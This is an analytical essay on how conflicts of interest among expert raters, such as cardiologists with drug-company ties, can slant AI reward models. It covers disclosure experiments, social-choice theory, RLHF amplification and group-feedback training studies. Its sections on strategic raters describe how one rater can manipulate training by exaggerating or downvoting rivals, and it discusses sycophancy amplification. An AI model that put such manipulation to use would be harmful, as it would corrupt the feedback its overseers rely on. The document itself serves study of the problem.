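Financial experts often rate models after leaving the firm whose products they sold, and doctors may do so after a consulting contract ends. In *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, Chen and Gesche tested whether bias persists after the incentive is gone. They paid advisers a bonus for recommending a lottery that only people who enjoy risk should choose. The advisers then chose a lottery for themselves and recommended one to a new client, without a bonus. These advisers chose and recommended the risky lottery up to six times as often as advisers who had never been offered a bonus.

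The advisers also chose the option they had recommended when their own money was at stake, whereas someone who had merely lied for the bonus would have gone back to the safer one. A plausible explanation is that they had come to believe their own recommendation, since changing it as soon as the bonus stopped would have been awkward to admit, even to themselves. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) applies this finding to British financial advice, where regulators had banned commissions. A laboratory session can't show whether such an effect lasts for years, but the result suggests that asking only about current contracts would miss some ties that matter.

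Bias can also depend on when advisers learn about an incentive. In the *Bribing the Self* experiments, advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission that depended on their choice. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who had already evaluated them privately. *Bribing the Self* attributes this to self-deception, meaning that the early knowledge changed what advisers believed about the investments. The bias persisted with even a minimal justification but disappeared when the researchers removed every justification.

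By this account, the two-drug example meets nearly all the conditions for self-deception. The cardiologist knows about her contract before she opens the first answer, and because guidelines accept both drugs, she can always find a respectable reason for preferring drug A.

### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure is the most common response to conflicts of interest. It is meant to let listeners discount advice from someone who stands to gain, but in an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), it made listeners worse off. Daylian Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

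The participants were 147 students, who guessed the value of six jars of coins. About half were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less as the error grew, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.

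The researchers divided the advisers into three groups. In one, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Estimators in one of these two groups knew nothing about the conflict. In the other, the researchers disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Advisers also recorded private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far the advice departed from what the advisers believed.

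| Average per jar (true average value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
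| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict added $3.32 to their private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict added $7.10. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, although that increase could be chance (p = 0.11). The suggestions had risen by $4, so the larger discount did not make up for the extra exaggeration. The estimators' errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell by about a fifth (p = 0.052).

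The results are harder to interpret because students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. The average guess after disclosure was within two cents of the true average, but individual guesses were further off, apparently because they were more scattered.

A follow-up with 261 people avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. Each estimator also kept the same adviser for all four houses, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,000. Disclosure led the estimators to discount the advice by about $14,000 more, a significant change but less than the $19,000 increase in the suggestions.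 The estimators' earnings fell by more than a third. A later researcher who repeated the house-price experiment also found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, but found little or no effect on the people they advised, so the effect on advisers is better established.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners discount too little

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is moral licensing. Most people who give advice want to help the listener as well as themselves, which normally restrains them, but taking advantage may feel fair once the listener has been warned. The second is strategic exaggeration, which requires no change of conscience. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say, and raise their figures to compensate. The coin-jar results fit either explanation.

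Listeners discount too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others from someone who wanted them to answer too low. Others read that the number was random, or saw a vague warning like those in companies' small print. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

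Disclosure can also put social pressure on the listener. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes research showing that people who hear an adviser admit to a conflict trust the advice less but feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. In one experiment, advisers earned a reward if the listener chose the worse of two dice lotteries. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed the bad advice, and with disclosure 81% did.

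In other settings, admitting bias makes an adviser sound more expert. Researchers showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon discussing surgery and radiation for prostate cancer. Of the men who heard him add that he was biased towards surgery because he was a surgeon and knew more about it, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who did not hear this. A vendor could make a similar mistake by reading "consultant to the maker of drug A" on a cardiologist's form and taking it mainly as a sign that she knew the drug well.

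### Experiments in which disclosure improved advice

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Koch and Schmidt found this in experiments where listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish advisers, and Sah found it when advisers worked under professional norms of putting the client first.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments mostly made lying unrealistically easy to recognise. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a very narrow range, and many advisers gave figures outside it, so listeners who saw the feedback could tell that the adviser had lied. Church and Kuang's listeners only had to choose sanctions, and the rules of the experiment punished liars automatically, whether or not the listener had noticed the lie. In some of Sah's designs, the medical advisers knew that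 the option they stood to gain from was clearly worse for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly defend theirs. The medical advisers might therefore have behaved better because of medical norms or simply because they had no excuse. When Sah removed the excuse in both settings, disclosure reduced plain lying under medical norms, but Cain and Banker argue that this is not evidence about sincere bias.

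Cain has an interest in this dispute, having co-authored the experiments that the later ones challenged. But anyone can check the objection against the experimental designs, and it seems largely right. It also applies especially to raters. When the cardiologist prefers one of two acceptable drugs, nobody can show that she is lying, and she probably isn't. The favourable experiments are a better guide to errors that a second expert could identify, such as a misreported dose or an invented legal precedent.

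The objection does not show that the coin-jar result holds generally either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Conflicted advisers in the earlier coin-jar experiment earned more when the guess was higher, whereas a cardiologist gets nothing extra when her rating favours drug A, so she has less reason to exaggerate on purpose.

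Comparing two answers also limits exaggeration, because the rater can only pick one. If she already prefers drug A in a close case, she can't express a stronger preference for it. In a rubric, however, she could give convenient dosing eight points when she thinks it deserves five, if she feels that her declaration has dealt with the conflict.

### Whether a laboratory could use disclosure better

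According to Cain, disclosure should still help recipients who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors who deal with conflicted advisers repeatedly. A patient with one doctor can't work out the right discount, but a laboratory with thousands of ratings might be able to, by comparing raters who have a tie with raters who don't.

Suppose cardiologists with no connection to either company prefer the drug A answer in 50% of comparisons, and consultants for its maker prefer it in 60% on similar questions. The difference of ten percentage points is an estimate of the slant, and the laboratory could correct for it or give the consultants' ratings less weight. Some of the difference might reflect real knowledge of the drug, so the laboratory would still need to examine the consultants' reasons. With only a handful of cardiologists, it would be hard to separate a slant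 from the opinions of one or two people.

A comparison of this kind also resembles a remedy that helped listeners in a later experiment. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice and the contrast was made explicit. An AI laboratory is also largely free of the social pressure that affects patients, because it can adjust the weight of a rating in a database without facing the cardiologist who gave it. In the dice experiments, compliance with bad advice fell from 84% to 52% when a third party revealed the conflict instead of the adviser.

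But it would have to measure the slant after the raters disclosed their conflicts. In the coin-jar experiment, the advisers whose conflict stayed hidden added $3.32 to their private estimates, while a separate group whose conflict was disclosed added $7.10. A recipient who calculated the discount from the first group and applied it to the second would have removed less than half of the exaggeration.

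The disclosure must also be specific. A laboratory could learn almost nothing about a comparison between drugs A and B from "I have relationships with industry," but it could sort the ratings if it knew the company's name, the product and the dates of the contract. But questions can also be too narrow. When India's insurance regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, Anagol and colleagues found that agents recommended that type much less and turned to others with high commissions that they did not have to reveal. A vendor that asked about consulting fees but not about shares could likewise count raters who owned stock in the maker of drug A as unconflicted, and comparing them with the conflicted raters would then understate the slant.

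Finally, someone has to link each expert's declaration to her ratings. If the vendor files the cardiologist's declaration with her licence and sends the laboratory anonymous preference data, the reward model learns from her choices exactly as it would have without the declaration. She may also believe that someone is correcting for her conflict, and that belief seems to have made the advisers less restrained.

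## Theory: how one rater with an interest can move a model

One cardiologist's influence on a model depends on how the laboratory combines her ratings with everyone else's. The method also determines whether she can gain by exaggerating. Economists have studied both problems in voting for decades, and computer scientists have recently begun applying their results to training AI models.

### Averages and medians

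Suppose five cardiologists score an answer recommending drug A on a scale from 0 to 10. Four of them give it 5. The fifth consults for the drug's maker and believes the answer deserves 7. If she reports 7, the average is 5.4, but if she reports 10, it rises to 6.0, which is closer to her 7. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the laboratory can't assume that the score she reports is the one she believes.

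The median, or middle score, is 5 whichever number she reports. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain why the median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting her view. If a rater's true score is above the median, reporting a higher one changes nothing, because her score was already in the upper half. Reporting a lower one either changes nothing or pulls the median down, away from her view. The reverse holds for a rater below the median.

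This guarantee covers only raters who want the final score to be as close as possible to their own opinion. A rater who thought the answer deserved 4 but wanted it to score as high as possible could sometimes raise its score by lying. If the other four scores were 4, 5, 6 and 7, she would raise the median from 5 to 6 by reporting 10 instead of 4.

The median also fails once most raters share the interest. If three of the five cardiologists consult for the maker and honestly score the answer 7, the median rises to 7, while the average is only 6.2. On a panel of three, two such members are enough. Few panels will have a majority of consultants for one company, but everyone on a panel could easily share a professional interest.

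When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, the equivalent of the median is a majority vote, and a small group can decide a close vote. Suppose 100 cardiologists compare an answer recommending drug A with one recommending drug B. Ninety are indifferent and choose as if tossing a coin, and ten always choose drug A. Drug A then wins the majority about 83% of the time, drug B wins about 12% of the time, and the rest are ties.

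### From comparisons to a reward gap

Laboratories usually pool raters' comparisons by fitting a reward model instead of holding a vote. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, to turn the gap *d* between the reward model's scores for two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first.

With the same 100 cardiologists, drug A gets ten certain votes and about half of the other ninety, so it wins 55% of comparisons. A gap of *d* = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, reproduces this share. At this point the reward model accurately matches the raters' votes, but the slant can grow in the next step, when developers train the main model to earn a high reward.

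Developers normally subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Without it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the usual version of this objective. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the whole process that leads from ratings to a trained model.) If the model starts out recommending each drug half the time, and *q* is the share of answers that recommend drug A after training, then training looks for the *q* that maximises

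*q* × *d* − β × [*q* ln(2*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln(2(1 − *q*))]

The first term is the extra reward from recommending drug A. The bracket measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and is zero when *q* is one half. β is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *d*/β, so the odds that the model recommends drug A after training are e^(*d*/β).

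If β is 1, the odds are about 1.22 to 1, and the model recommends drug A 55% of the time, as the raters did. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1, and the model recommends it 88% of the time. Xiao and colleagues used both values in their experiments. The odds depend only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

If the model doesn't start at 50%, training multiplies its starting odds by the same factor. The table shows the results for a reward gap of 0.20.

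| Share recommending drug A before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 99% |

With no penalty, the model would always recommend drug A. Xiao and colleagues make the same point with an even smaller majority. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the reward model records this correctly, a model that maximises reward alone will give that answer every time.

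The same amplification can happen without further training if a laboratory has the model write several answers and shows the user only the one with the highest reward. If every drug A answer scored 0.20 more than every drug B answer, and the model wrote both kinds equally often, the best of four answers would recommend drug A 94% of the time. A gap of 0.002 would have the same effect, because only the order of the scores matters.

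Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their mathematics applies to any property of an answer, including recommending drug A. They prove that training makes a property more common when answers that have it are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. They also tested this prediction on public reward models. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common when the reward model scored agreement above correction on average, and rarer when it scored correction higher.

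Their analysis also shows why a slant matters most when two answers are otherwise equal. Under weak training pressure, the direction of the model's change depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer a drug A answer to a drug B answer. Suppose drug A wins 55% to 45% in nine pairings out of ten, but loses 99% to 1% in the tenth because its answer misses a dangerous interaction. The nine wins add about 0.18 to the average, and the loss subtracts about 0.46. The reward then favours drug B, even though raters leaned towards drug A in most pairings.

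### Which assumptions real training breaks

The 88% figure comes from a deliberately simple model, whose least realistic assumption is probably that ten raters in a hundred always choose drug A. The prescribing studies suggest a much weaker slant. Mitchell and colleagues compared oncologists with themselves and found that payments were associated with a rise in prescribing of 7.4 percentage points for one drug and 1.7 for another. If the ten consultants chose drug A 7.4 points more often than their colleagues, it would win about 50.7% of comparisons, and a model trained with β at 0.1 would recommend it about 57% of the time. If they chose it 1.7 points more often, the model would recommend it about 52% of the time.

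The calculation also assumes that the other ninety raters are indifferent and choose either answer with equal probability. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent raters in two rating datasets erred in systematic directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Indifferent cardiologists might similarly favour the longer or more confident answer, which could strengthen the slant towards drug A or outweigh it.

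*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats them all as sharing one underlying preference. With only two answers, the formula still fits the pooled share perfectly, but it doesn't record that the whole lead came from ten people. With many answers and many kinds of rater, the fit is no longer exact, and the error can be in either direction.

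A perfect fit also requires a very large number of comparisons. With 100, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.20, as large as the gap itself, so chance could cancel the consultants' effect or double it. A laboratory with few ratings on heart drugs could end up with a model that leans towards one of them by chance.

The calculation also assumes that training runs until it reaches the exact optimum. Developers have limited computing power and often stop early, which leaves the model closer to where it began. Models also don't start from an even split. When Xiao and colleagues generated two answers at random, the starting model's relative probabilities for them were very often close to 0 or 1, and training barely shifts such a model unless the penalty is weak.

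Finally, real answers also differ in clarity, length and accuracy, and these differences could easily change the reward by more than 0.20. When a system picks the best of four answers, the clearest would often win whichever drug it recommended. The 0.20 gap between the drugs would still shift the odds, but much less than the 94% figure implies.

Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that one-sixth to one-third of labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. This result concerns the overall strength of the signal, and a reward model could keep nearly all of its ability to tell good medical answers from bad ones while still having a slight bias between two good ones.

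### Raters who misreport on purpose

So far the ten consultants have chosen the answer they prefer. A strategic rater instead gives whatever ratings will move the model towards what she wants. She can only choose one answer or the other in a single comparison, but she can exaggerate her preference over many comparisons, because the reward model treats consistent choices as a sign of a strong preference. If she slightly prefers drug A and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, she can exaggerate by choosing it every time.

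A rater can also help the option she favors by marking down its rival. Standard training pools raters' comparisons in a way that resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for the options ranked below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this can give raters a reason to misreport. Under such a rule, a cardiologist who wanted the model to favor drug A could vote against answers recommending drug B whenever they were compared with weaker answers that recommended neither drug.

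In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that raters can manipulate two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences. One method chooses the option that gives the raters the greatest total satisfaction. Their example needs only two raters and two options, which could be the two drugs. One rater cares only about convenience and the other only about low cost. The drug A answer scores 0.75 for convenience and 0 for low cost, and the drug B answer scores 0.5 for each. If both raters are honest, drug B wins with a total of 1.0 against 0.75.

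Now suppose the first rater pretends to see low cost as a drawback. Her reported satisfaction with drug B falls from 0.5 to zero, so drug B's total drops to 0.5 and drug A wins with 0.75. Her true satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls. The lie also works against the second method, which tries to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible.

In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose she benefits slightly from an answer that is useless to the other raters, who all want a different one. Her answer also scores very high on some feature that no rater values, such as unusual layout. She claims to care intensely about layout, and the method selects her answer. The proof relies on an extreme case in which one rater can claim a preference as strong as all the others' combined, so it shows that the method offers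 no guarantee against such damage, but not that the damage is likely.

### The cost of preventing manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, performs badly in some cases. With *k* raters, it achieves only about 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in those cases, or about a tenth with ten raters, even if the laboratory collects more data.

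The proof uses a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If a voting rule involves no chance and can elect any of three or more candidates, it is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her first choice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to AI training by turning an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer the model could give, and each voter becomes a rater. A rater values her first choice at 1, her second at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing. Any strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one fixed rater or always choose from at most two of the answers.

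Both possibilities can turn out badly. Suppose the method always picks the first rater's favourite, and she puts last year's standard drug first and drug B second. The other nine all put drug B first and the old drug last. The method picks the old drug, which gives a total satisfaction of about 1, while drug B would have given about 10. If the method can only choose between two fixed answers, everyone may want something else, and the total is then close to zero. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If ten raters have ten different favourites but share a second choice, a strategyproof lottery will rarely pick the answer that would please them all.

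The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, since nobody can manipulate a simple majority vote between two drugs. But a model learns from many questions at once and can give countless answers to each, so ordinary training isn't a series of separate votes between two options.

### A median-based method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding assumptions. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each rater, with a weight for each feature of an answer, and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it scores each possible model using the least favourable medians consistent with the data, then chooses the model with the highest score.

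They prove that this method is approximately strategyproof. A rater may still gain by lying, because errors in estimating the weights can shift a median in her favour. But her maximum gain shrinks as she rates more comparisons, roughly halving each time their number quadruples, provided her comparisons cover the full range of what a model might do. The model also approaches the best possible average satisfaction as both the number of raters and the number of comparisons per rater grow. But part of the error grows in proportion to the number of raters, so a laboratory that doubled its raters would need four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant.

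The proofs require that a model be able to adjust every feature of an answer independently, which seems to be the hardest condition to meet in medicine. A model can make an answer more cautious without making it more technical, but it can't recommend a drug with the convenience of drug A and the price of drug B if no such drug exists. The proofs also assume that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features. Finally, the laboratory has to know which ratings came from the same person, and it may not if a vendor sends it pooled data.

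Other researchers would use money to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check the right answer, for example by comparing a rater's reports with other people's. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) explores another approach, pooling feedback over repeated rounds in a way that gives selfish workers a reason to be truthful.

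### Raters who always choose their favourite

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found a case in which ordinary pooled training is strategyproof after all. They assume that raters are deterministic, meaning that each always chooses the answer she prefers, however slight her preference. The trained model then behaves as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the answer she would choose.

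A rater can't manipulate this arrangement, because she controls only her vote on each question, and voting for the answer she prefers makes that answer more likely. She can't express a stronger preference, since she already chooses her favourite every time.

The result changes when raters are inconsistent, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Someone who mildly prefers drug A then chooses it in, say, 60% of comparisons, and can exaggerate by choosing it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under these conditions exaggerating always benefits the rater, and exaggerating more always benefits them more. This agrees with Kleine Buening and colleagues, who also assume inconsistent raters. Real experts are probably somewhere between perfectly consistent and as inconsistent as the model assumes, and the more consistent they are, the less they can gain by exaggerating.

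The proof applies to a model that matches the raters' choices, like the one with β at 1, and doesn't cover the extra amplification from a weaker penalty. It also assumes that the training questions resemble those users later ask, and that raters' preferences depend on a fixed set of features. Strategyproof voting of this kind can still serve people badly when a few have strong preferences and most have weak ones in the opposite direction. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including comparisons of AI answers, because people's preferences did not conflict in that extreme way.

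The two-drug example has a different problem if raters are deterministic, meaning they always choose the drug they think is better. If the cardiologist thinks the drugs are exactly equal, she chooses drug A half the time, but if her consulting contract makes drug A seem even slightly better, she chooses it every time. A tiny bias is enough to make her one of the ten raters who always prefer drug A, without her ever having to exaggerate.

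### Sincere bias

Strategyproofness removes the incentive to misreport, but it does not correct for an expert who sincerely believes that drug A is better because of her ties to its maker. Her ratings are truthful and still biased. In the example with five scores, she raised the average from 5.0 to 5.4 by reporting the 7 she believed in, and from 5.4 to 6.0 by exaggerating; guaranteeing honest reports would prevent only the second increase.

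Strategyproof methods also differ in how much sincere bias they let through. Voting question by question lets all of it through, so if ten raters in a hundred sincerely prefer drug A and the rest split evenly, the model recommends drug A 55% of the time. Taking the median of the five scores blocks the bias completely, as long as the biased raters are a minority. But the median would also block the score of a lone cardiologist who gave the answer a 2 because she knew of a danger to patients with failing kidneys.

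This research also measures success in a way that doesn't suit expert raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues try to maximise the raters' average satisfaction, assuming that the raters represent the people whose preferences the model should follow. That assumption is reasonable when members of the public say how a chatbot should discuss politics, but less reasonable for cardiologists, because the aim is to help patients. A consultant's fondness for drug A would count as one of the preferences to satisfy, so even the "best possible" model would lean towards her client.

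Sincere bias is probably more common among expert raters than strategic bias. A strategic rater needs some idea of how the laboratory combines ratings and what other raters think. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to manipulate a vote when they lack such information, although they warn against relying on ignorance for protection. The cardiologist also has little to gain, since the maker of drug A can't normally see her ratings. However, the results on strategic feedback would apply directly if a company secretly paid several raters to favour its drug.

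Honest ratings can also produce a slanted model, depending on who rates what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) found this in *Feedback Gerrymandering* by changing only which people judged which items. Suppose a vendor sends questions about heart drugs to its most experienced cardiologists, who are also more likely to have consulting contracts. Consultants might then make up three in ten of the raters on those questions instead of one in ten. Drug A would then win 65% of comparisons, and the reward gap would triple to about 0.62.

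In theory, a laboratory could cancel a sincere slant by adjusting the rewards. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making an unwanted property more common. In the simple two-drug case, this penalty equals the reward gap, so the laboratory would subtract 0.20 from the reward for every answer that recommended drug A. But if the gap arose because the consultants knew the drug better, the subtraction would make the model's advice worse.

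## Experiments on models: whether a slant reaches the answers

None of the relevant experiments used raters with known financial ties. Nobody appears to have trained one model on ratings from cardiologists who consult for a drug company, trained another on ratings from cardiologists who don't, and compared the models' advice. In the closest experiment, researchers trained separate models on feedback from different social groups. Other researchers instead changed the text a model read before answering, or recorded what models on the market recommend.

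### Models trained on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through an online research platform. Each person rated five AI answers on five qualities, including toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in total. All the questions were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were very offensive. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, so that differences between groups would come from the raters, not the topics.

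Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards preferred answers without a separate reward model. They repeated the comparisons on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

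Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback was also about 5 points. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

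A little surprisingly, conservative and Black participants gave answers higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. A plausible reason is that training on ratings from people who already find most answers considerate does less to improve a model. A consultant's bias could have a similar side effect. If she gave high scores to every answer that recommended drug A, including the badly explained ones, the model might learn to recommend drug A more often and explain it less well.

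People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The differences between groups still showed up in the models, so a slant can affect a model even when the group's members don't all share it.

Each of these models learned from only one group, whereas consultants for one company would normally be a small part of a laboratory's raters. If the effect were proportional, replacing a tenth of one group with members of the other would move the model by about half a percentage point. The shift could be larger if the training penalty is weak, because theory predicts amplification in that case.

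Ali and colleagues also checked whether the differences spread to qualities they had not trained, and found no significant sign that they did. For example, training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings made no detectable difference to emotional awareness. If a bias towards drug A behaved the same way, a laboratory could run broad tests of clarity, tact and safety without detecting it.

Feedback on one quality can still change another. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 6.8 points in emotional awareness, almost as much as the 8.3 points gained by models trained on emotional awareness directly. The differences between groups did not detectably carry over from one quality to another, but any spillover may have been too small to detect.

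### What happens to disagreement

In another part of the experiment, Ali and colleagues prepared the same toxicity ratings in five ways before training. About three people, on average, had rated each answer.

| How the researchers treated disagreement | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Took the majority view | −0.158 |
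| Used one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority view. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

Some of the gap may reflect how much data each method kept. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement discarded most of them. The fairest comparison is probably between averaging and using one rater's score, because both give each answer one score. Averaging still did much better, which suggests that the other raters' opinions added useful information.

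The two methods that worked best in the experiment would let a lone consultant's score influence the result even when her colleagues agreed with each other, which is a drawback for a laboratory worried about conflicts of interest. A majority vote or the median would discard her score in that case.

The training method mattered even more. Ali and colleagues compared direct preference optimization with group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers and learns from how each one scores against the others. With feedback on both toxicity and emotional awareness, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization reduced it by only 0.020. The same slanted ratings might therefore have a clear effect in one laboratory and almost none in another, depending on the training method.

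### What lay raters and small models can tell us

The participants were members of the public who spent about ten minutes judging remarks about gender. Cardiologists comparing two drugs have years of training and a shared body of evidence, which should bring their judgements closer together. Conflicts of interest might then affect those judgements less. But a consulting contract concerns one product, so it could influence a cardiologist more consistently than sex or politics influences a person's view of a rude remark.

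Doctors also often disagree with each other. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently choose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. Individual physicians agreed with the ordinary users who had originally rated the answers only 60% to 64% of the time. Lay ratings are therefore a poor guide to which answer doctors will prefer, but doctors disagree with each other enough that a slant could go unnoticed.

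The models in the group experiment were small, and the researchers changed only a limited set of added weights. A large commercial model has been trained on far more text about both drugs, which may make its preference harder to shift. But it may also be better at learning what a group of raters has in common, such as a fondness for one drug. We can't tell from Ali and colleagues' results which effect is stronger.

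Toxicity and emotional awareness are mainly matters of style, while choosing a drug is a matter of content. In the *Autorubric* experiment, style improved more than content, so a preference for drug A might be harder to train into a model than politeness. The group experiment is good evidence that ordinary, sincere differences between raters can reach a model's answers, but weak evidence of how far a cardiologist's contract would move those answers. In other tests, researchers have shifted models by deliberately slanting a small share of the feedback.

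### How far one criterion can reach

A preference between two answers applies to one question, although a reward model may generalise from it. A rubric can apply more widely, because developers can turn its criteria into general rules. Lyu and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describe a way to do this.

They began with the 7,034 questions that the physicians had judged. For each one, they gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for judging the answers. A physician then corrected the draft, a second physician audited the changes, and the rubric went back for another round unless both approved it. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

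The project paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for a total of 632 hours of work, a little over five minutes per question. That may be enough to catch a wrong dose, but it leaves little time to ask why a rubric rewards convenience over price.

Writing rubrics this way was still too expensive for the number of questions the researchers wanted to cover, so they looked for patterns. They sorted the rubrics by the urgency of the question, the uncertainty of the medical facts, the user's expertise and the type of task. Within each category they grouped similar rubrics and summarised what recurred. Physicians then revised the summaries until they agreed, which produced 119 general principles. Under one principle, for serious questions that need an in-person examination, the model should state its limits, avoid a definitive diagnosis and suggest a suitable clinician or test.

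The researchers then collected 16,872 new medical questions. GPT-5.1 classified each question, retrieved the matching principles and turned them into criteria for that question, so no physician had to write the new criteria. An average of 22.9 principles applied to each question, so the average principle affected the grading of about 3,200 questions.

Training on the physicians' original rubrics raised a small model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. A larger model trained with the whole method reached 33.4%. The principles can influence an answer twice, first through training and again when the finished model uses them to revise its draft.

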